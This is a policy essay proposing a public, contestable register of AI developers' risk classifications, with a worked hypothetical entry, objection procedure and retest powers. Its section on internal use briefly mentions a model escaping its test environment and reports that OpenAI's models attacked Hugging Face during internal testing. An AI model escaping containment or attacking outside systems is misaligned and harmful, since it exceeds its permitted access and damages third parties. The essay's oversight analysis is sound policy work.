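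For one year, companies could use a shorter form for ingredients already on the market, and according to Steptoe's *US Food and Drug Administration Publishes Proposed Rule*, they would not have to include the basis for their safety conclusion. Ronholm and Hansen (2026), in *A Regulatory Mirage*, a critique for the advocacy group Consumer Reports, object to this shortcut and doubt that the FDA has enough staff for the extra work. They are right that reviewers can test little without knowing the basis for a conclusion. But the agency currently doesn't know what most of these ingredients are, so even a bare list would help it decide which ones to ask more about, and it could require full notices later.

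The FDA estimates that the reform would cost about $10.5 million a year, and between $7,800 and $53,100 for each small company affected. It could not estimate the benefits because it lacks data on how many people are harmed by undisclosed ingredients. The reform may also fail in court. In *FDA's Proposed GRAS Rule*, Kelley Drye expects a debate about whether the agency has the legal authority to require notices.

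### The two systems compared

The table below applies the five conditions for a contestable decision to the two systems. The American column covers an ingredient whose maker has not notified the FDA, under the law as of December 2026.

| Condition | EU chemicals | Undisclosed US food ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can see the decision | Usually, except for small quantities that the company considers harmless | No |
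| Outsiders can see the rule | Yes, in the regulation | Yes, in the statute and FDA rules |
| The company gives its grounds | Partly, if it departs from other companies' classifications | Safety data must be public, but not the company's reasoning |
| Outsiders can object | Yes, and authorities must follow up on complaints | They can petition the FDA, if they learn of the ingredient |
| Someone else can overturn the decision | Yes, the Commission | Yes, the FDA |

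Both systems use a public rule, and in both an authority can overturn the company's decision. The main difference is that European officials and rivals can usually find the decision.

### Why an AI register would have less disagreement to show

The chemicals inventory can reveal errors because many companies classify the same substance, but usually only one developer classifies a given AI model. If Larkfield registers Tern 2 as below its biological weapons threshold, there will be no other entry to compare it with. A rule like the EU's, under which companies are asked to explain why their classification differs from the strictest one submitted, would never require Larkfield to explain its own.

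Competitors' entries for their own models could help a little. If a competitor's model gets the same biology scores as Tern 2 and the competitor places it above the threshold, readers have reason to ask Larkfield why it classified Tern 2 differently. But the chemical companies all apply the same legal criteria to the same solvent, while AI developers mostly apply their own thresholds to models that differ in many ways. Two developers' entries may therefore differ even if the developers don't disagree.

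Models with downloadable weights are a partial exception, because several companies can offer the same model to customers and each could classify it. But testing whether a model can help with biological weapons is expensive and few companies have the experts to do it, so they might repeat the original developer's conclusion without adding any evidence.

AI models also tend to be replaced sooner than chemicals. Companies have sold titanium dioxide for about a century, so an official classification could still be useful after five years of argument. Larkfield would probably have replaced Tern 2 several times in those five years.

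## What should a public register of model classifications contain, and who could challenge an entry?

A useful register entry would show which threshold the developer applied to a model, whether it placed the model above or below that threshold, and why, in enough detail for an outsider to spot weak reasoning. Anyone could then object, the developer would have to answer within weeks, and a regulator could order a new test and change the classification. None of the laws and proposals below combines all of these features, but most of the features already exist somewhere.

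### What existing proposals would make public

McKernon and colleagues proposed a national register of models in *AI Model Registries*. Developers would register each model before deployment, describe their tests and results, and check the entry twice a year. Only approved officials could read the entries, though the public could look up whether a developer had registered a particular model. They favor secrecy because test results could help attackers or encourage developers to race each other, and because a private register would face less public scrutiny and less resistance from developers, making it quicker to set up. They are probably right about the speed. But a microbiologist who doubts Larkfield's classification of Tern 2 would learn only that Larkfield had registered the model.

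*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sorts information by who should receive it. Only governments would learn how a developer built a model and where people use it. Information about test results, incidents and safeguards would also go to other participating developers and to independent experts who can keep it secure. Including these developers and experts is a good idea, because some evidence is too dangerous to publish but still needs critics outside government. However, the microbiologist would see the evidence only if she became one of the experts.

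Some bills in Congress call for more openness. The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, a Senate bill, would set up a public registry of frontier models at NIST, the federal standards agency. Developers would have to register a model before selling it, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. Legisletter's *H.R. 8094* describes a House bill under which the Federal Trade Commission would run a searchable database of benchmark and risk-test results.

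The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. Congress in July. Developers would have to publish a report with each new frontier model, including every assessment of catastrophic risk and its results. The Commerce Department would publish a list of large developers, but not their models or classifications. Readers would have to collect those from each company's website, though the department could prescribe a standard format.

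The bill would also stop states from requiring developers to disclose thresholds and test results. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), and without that restriction New York's office could create a register through rulemaking. A separate Senate draft would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). If Congress overrode state laws without requiring developers to register their classifications, it would block the easiest way to create a register in the United States.

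### Which models need an entry

The duty to file should depend on something a developer can't argue about. A Senate bill (U.S. Congress, 2026) defines a frontier model as one that performs, or could be modified to perform, at a high level on tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. This definition describes the danger better than computing power does, but it would be circular as a rule for filing. Larkfield could conclude that Tern 2 isn't dangerous and so needs no entry, and nobody else would see that conclusion.

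The FRONTIER Act uses computing power instead, with a limit of 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. The department could raise this limit but not lower it, which seems a mistake because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Brundage and colleagues advise that any legal definition of frontier AI tied to audits should be able to change over time, and so should the definition a register uses.

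### The entry, field by field

Some of the register's fields come from a proposal for disclosure before training starts. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, suggested that companies state the capability level they expect, whether it will approach a threshold, which outside bodies will test the model, and how many weeks those bodies will have. An outsider could later compare the plan with what happened.

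The table below gives a complete entry for Tern 2, with invented results. The third column shows which of the five conditions for a contestable decision each field helps meet: a visible decision, a stated rule, stated grounds, a way to object, and someone else with the power to overturn the decision. "New here" marks an inference from the evidence on AI and other industries, not a requirement in the laws and proposals discussed.

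| Field | Larkfield's entry | Condition | Who already asks for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Tern 2, version 2.0, on sale from 1 March 2027 | Visible decision | California, New York and the FRONTIER Act, in release reports |
| Threshold applied | Biological weapons, framework of 10 January 2027: "significant help to a person with an ordinary science degree". Larkfield's measure is 20 percentage points more workable plans than with a search engine. | Stated rule | California, New York and the FRONTIER Act, in the company's framework. Repeating it for each model, with a measure: new here |
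| Classification | Below the threshold | Visible decision | The EU, for exempted systems. A standard statement for models: new here |
| Grounds | "Tern 2 raised the share of workable plans by 15 points, which is under our limit. Two of three outside biologists called its help modest." | Stated grounds | The EU's original AI Act, for exempted systems |
| Tests and results | Written questions: above the experts' average. Planning trial: 9 of 20 graduates with Tern 2 made a workable plan, and 6 of 20 with a search engine. Attempts by three biologists to get dangerous help: one week. | Stated grounds | *AI Model Registries* and Kolt and colleagues, but not for the public |
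| Limits of the tests | Small trial. No laboratory work. No further training of the model to bring out its abilities. | Stated grounds | The FRONTIER Act, from outside assessors. From the developer: new here |
| Outside evaluators | Three biologists, whom Larkfield chose and paid a flat fee. They had the version without filters. | Stated grounds | Belfield, for names and time. Who paid: new here |
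| Dissent | One biologist called the help serious. No committee member disagreed with the decision. | Stated grounds | New here |
| Responsible officer | Head of safety, with name and an address for objections | Route to object | A contact: California, New York and the FRONTIER Act. A named officer who signs the classification: new here |
| Date and next review | Decided 22 February 2027. Review by 22 August, or sooner if Larkfield retrains the model, gives it new tools, releases its weights or gets a test result above its limit. | Visible decision | *AI Model Registries*, for reviews twice a year. Publishing the events that force a review: new here |
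| Objections | None so far | Route to object, power to overturn | New here |

The measure in the threshold field makes the rest of the entry testable. "Significant help" could mean almost anything, but outsiders can check Larkfield's results against a threshold of 20 percentage points. Larkfield should have to set that number before testing, as OpenAI does with its indicative thresholds, and explain any later change. A developer could still choose a lenient number, but outsiders could compare it with other companies' numbers and ask for a reason.

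One objection to registers is that lawyers will fill them with stock phrases. If companies only had to give grounds for a classification, Larkfield might write that "a holistic assessment identified no unacceptable risk", and other companies might do the same. The fields for group sizes, results and omitted tests are harder to fill with such phrases. The register's staff should also return incomplete entries, as the European Chemicals Agency now must. Fixed fields could encourage companies to run the cheapest tests that fill them, so the list of omitted tests matters as much as the list of completed ones.

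A more serious worry is that testers may keep quiet if they know the public will read their doubts in the dissent field, or that Larkfield may hire less critical testers. Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose safety tests could deter some developers from testing rigorously at all, and suggest protecting companies from liability for what they report. The state laws that kept environmental audits secret provide only thin evidence that secrecy helps.

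Three rules could limit the damage without hiding the dissent. The public entry would give the number of dissenters and their main reason but not their names. Testers would send their findings to the regulator as well as to Larkfield, so the regulator would notice if the company left one out. The regulator also wouldn't treat a dissent that Larkfield disclosed promptly as proof of deliberate misclassification. Some testers would probably still soften their language, and nobody has measured how many.

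Naming an officer at Larkfield gives the microbiologist someone to write to and gives that officer a reason to read the entry before signing it. The FRONTIER Act would allow fines of up to $1 million for each day a violation continues. If Larkfield knowingly published a false result to avoid spending $40 million on safeguards, the fines could reach that amount after 40 days. However, the bill exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a careless classification might not be fined.

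### How one weak ground could be challenged

The microbiologist doesn't need access to Tern 2 to find a problem with the trial. In the trial, 45% of the graduates with Tern 2 made a workable plan, compared with 30% of those with a search engine. The difference is 15 points, but with 20 people in each group the approximate 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 20 + 0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.30

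or 30 points either way. The true effect could plausibly lie anywhere from a 15-point reduction to a 45-point increase, so the trial can't show that Tern 2 is below Larkfield's 20-point limit.

She can also show that the trial was too small from the start. If Tern 2 really raised the success rate from 30% to 50%, exactly at the limit, a trial of this size would find a statistically significant difference only about a quarter of the time. To find it 80% of the time, Larkfield would have needed about 93 people in each group.

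Her objection could therefore be two sentences long: "The planning trial does not support the classification, because its result does not rule out help far above the limit. Larkfield should repeat the trial with at least 186 people."

Larkfield could reply that its best estimate is still below the limit and that two biologists called the help modest. That is fair, but the third biologist's assessment and the written test suggest otherwise. A regulator might reasonably conclude that the evidence is inconclusive and order the larger trial. If the entry had given only the verdict, nobody outside Larkfield could have made this objection.

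### What only the regulator should see

Publishing everything about Tern 2's tests would be reckless, because a transcript in which a biologist got dangerous help could show an attacker what to ask. Publishing only the verdict would avoid that risk but would also make the objection to the trial impossible. Three levels of access would avoid both problems.

| Who can read it | What Larkfield files | Reason for the limit |
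|---|---|---|
| Everyone | The entry above | None |
| The regulator and vetted outside experts | Test questions, transcripts, methods that drew out dangerous help, and the steps of making a weapon that the model helped with most | They could help attackers, and published questions could end up in training data |
| The regulator only | Model design, training methods, security arrangements and dissenters' names | Trade secrets, theft and retaliation |

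The public entry could still help an attacker a little. If Tern 2 had the highest biology scores in the register, someone looking for help with a weapon might try it first, and if Larkfield had classified it too low, its safeguards would be weak. But an attacker can already try any model on sale and read the summary scores companies publish in system cards, so group totals add little. A breakdown showing which stage of weapon-making the model was best at would add more, so the regulator should keep it out of the public entry.

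Trade secrets are a weaker reason for secrecy here than they may seem. Belfield notes that expected capabilities, computing power and training dates can reveal a company's costs and release plans. But Larkfield would file its public entry when it released Tern 2, so the release would no longer be a secret. The entry would also contain nothing about how Larkfield built the model. Customers and rivals would learn how carefully Larkfield had tested it, which may be embarrassing but isn't a trade secret in any useful sense.

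People will dispute what belongs at each level. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that blacks out part of a release report would have to describe and justify what it removed and send the regulator the full text. Certain federal and state officials, but not members of the public, could ask for a review of a redaction in an outside assessor's report, and the department would have 30 days to decide. For a register of classifications, objectors should also be able to ask for a review, because an official may not notice that a missing number matters until someone tries to use it.

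Files that a government keeps confidential can still be breached. *AI Model Registries* cites the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, which affected 22.1 million records. The regulator should therefore store as little as it can, and shouldn't keep a copy of the model's weights if it can test the model on Larkfield's computers. If several states need the same confidential files, they could share them securely through an existing platform for financial regulators, according to *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026).

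### Who may object, and what they must show

Anyone, including rivals, should be able to challenge an entry without showing a special stake in the model. Rivals may want to slow Larkfield down, but they also know better than most people where tests go wrong.

Open access could produce a flood of complaints, especially now that one person with a chatbot can write hundreds in an afternoon. The regulator should filter objections by their content, not by who sent them. An objector would have to name a field in the entry and show one of three things:

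- the entry contradicts itself, the company's framework or another document the company has published
- a stated ground doesn't support the classification, like the small trial
- new evidence suggests that the model can do more than the entry claims.

An objection such as "AI is dangerous and Larkfield is greedy" would fail this test without any investigation. The register's staff could merge objections that make the same point and answer them once, publicly. They could also charge a fee to people who had repeatedly filed baseless objections, but a fee for everyone would mainly deter people without a company's backing.

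An objector should only have to raise a specific doubt, not prove that Tern 2 is above the threshold. Larkfield should then have to resolve the doubt, because it has the transcripts, the full model and the testers. The Midas Project's complaints about missing safeguards and risk tiers would have met this standard, because each compared one OpenAI document with another.

An objector with evidence that a model gives dangerous help should send it to the regulator privately. Collecting that evidence could break the company's terms of use, so Bommasani and colleagues recommend legal protection for outside evaluators. The Senate bill that would create the NIST registry also includes a government test-bed. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, independent researchers could use the test-bed at subsidised rates to run secure tests before a model's release. This access would help a university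 scientist more than a promise not to sue her, if she could test a version of the model without filters.

### Deadlines

A right to object does little good if the company can delay its reply until the model is obsolete. The FRONTIER Act has some short deadlines that a register could use. A very large developer would have 14 days to tell its outside assessor how it would correct a problem, and the assessor would have another seven to judge whether that was enough. These deadlines apply only between companies, assessors and officials, and the bill gives members of the public no right to a reply about a classification.

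The procedure below adapts them. The deadlines are new here, and the dates assume that the microbiologist objects on 15 March 2027.

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date for Tern 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff check that the objection names a field and gives a reason | 7 days | 22 March |
| Larkfield publishes its reply in the register | 14 days | 5 April |
| The regulator upholds the classification, changes it or orders a retest | 30 days | 5 May |
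| An evaluator repeats the test and the regulator decides | 60 days | 4 July |

The whole procedure could take 111 days. That is fast for a regulator, but Larkfield might be selling Tern 3 by July, so the decision should cover later models too. If the regulator finds that a 40-person trial can't support the classification of Tern 2, Larkfield shouldn't be able to use the same trial for Tern 3. Similarly, emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act would normally extend to modified versions of a model and to new models trained largely on its outputs.

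The entry should record every step, including objections that the regulator rejected and its reasons for rejecting them. Outsiders could then follow the progress of an objection, which they couldn't do with the Midas Project's complaint in California. This would also save the next objector from repeating a point the regulator had already considered.

### The power to retest

The regulator needs the power to order a new test and then replace Larkfield's classification with its own. Under the FRONTIER Act, the department could order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate assessment findings", but only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The assessors would judge whether the company reduces catastrophic risk enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh it. They would also determine whether the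 company had followed its own framework, including its thresholds. But the bill gives neither the assessors nor the department the power to replace the company's classification.

The regulator should also choose and pay the evaluator. The FRONTIER Act would license assessors and require them to disclose their funding, but the developer would still hire its own. That arrangement failed in Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. Larkfield would provide the version of Tern 2 without filters, and the regulator could check that this was the model its committee had classified.

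A stricter alternative is to test every powerful model before release. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). The department could demand the weights and training data, and fines would start at $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. This wouldn't depend on anyone noticing a weak entry in a register, but it would need far more testers than a register does, and governments don't have them yet.

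Even a regulator that retests only a few models could lack biologists, or its political superiors might not want to annoy a large employer. Kolt and colleagues argue that governments need technical competence, secure systems, legal authority and independence to use what developers report, and that building these will take significant time and talent. The FRONTIER Act would charge large developers fees only to cover the cost of registering them, so retests would need a broader levy. If the regulator missed a deadline, the objector should be able to ask a court to order a decision.

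The regulator should also retest a random sample of models that nobody has challenged. An objector can find a flaw only if the developer has disclosed enough to reveal it, so a false but well-written entry might attract no objections.

### The model's status during a challenge

Tern 2 should normally stay on sale while the regulator considers an objection. If every objection stopped sales, any rival could delay a competitor's launch by filing a brief statistical objection. The entry would carry a note about the challenge so customers could decide whether to wait.

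This should change if the regulator orders a retest, because it would then have found a serious doubt that Larkfield couldn't resolve. Until the result came in, Larkfield would have to use the main safeguards of the stricter class, such as filters on biological requests and identity checks for users who need exceptions. This would inconvenience some legitimate scientists for two months, but it would also give Larkfield a good reason to run a large enough trial in the first place.

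A release of the model's weights would need different treatment, because Larkfield can't recall copies people have already downloaded. The entry should appear at least 51 days before such a release, which is how long the first three steps of the procedure take. If the regulator ordered a retest, the release would have to wait for it. The Senate registry bill offers some precedent for a waiting period. PolicyRisk reports that the bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a model at least 21 days before release.

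Some evidence would justify stopping sales at once. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A first order would last up to 45 days. The developer could request a hearing within ten days, and the secretary would have to provide the evidence and decide within 30 days of the request. A final order would last 90 days and be renewable, but the developer could challenge it in court. These are sensible protections, and the Center for American Progress also argues that any restriction on a model should be subject to judicial review. But doubts about a 40-person trial would be very unlikely to show an imminent catastrophic risk, so the regulator also needs the milder power to require safeguards during a retest.

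### Models used only inside the company

An entry filed at release comes too late for some dangers. Larkfield's staff might use Tern 2 for months before release, and in that time someone could steal the model, or it could escape its test environment or help build Tern 3. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during internal testing. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a plan by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation to give the federal government a closer look at AI's role in developing new models.

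Publishing full entries for unreleased models would reveal companies' plans to their rivals and show thieves which models are worth stealing. Larkfield should instead file a confidential entry, with the same fields as the public one, before its staff start using the model for real work. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to send the department a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, much as California and New York do. Three months is a long time in AI development, so developers should also file a new entry whenever a model's classification changes.

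The public can't challenge an entry while it is confidential, but Larkfield's employees and outside testers could. They would need a confidential way to reach the regulator and protection from dismissal, which Bommasani and colleagues recommend for whistleblowers. When Larkfield released Tern 2, the confidential entry's date and classification would become public alongside the new entry. If Larkfield had placed the model above the threshold in November and below it in February, the microbiologist could ask what had changed.
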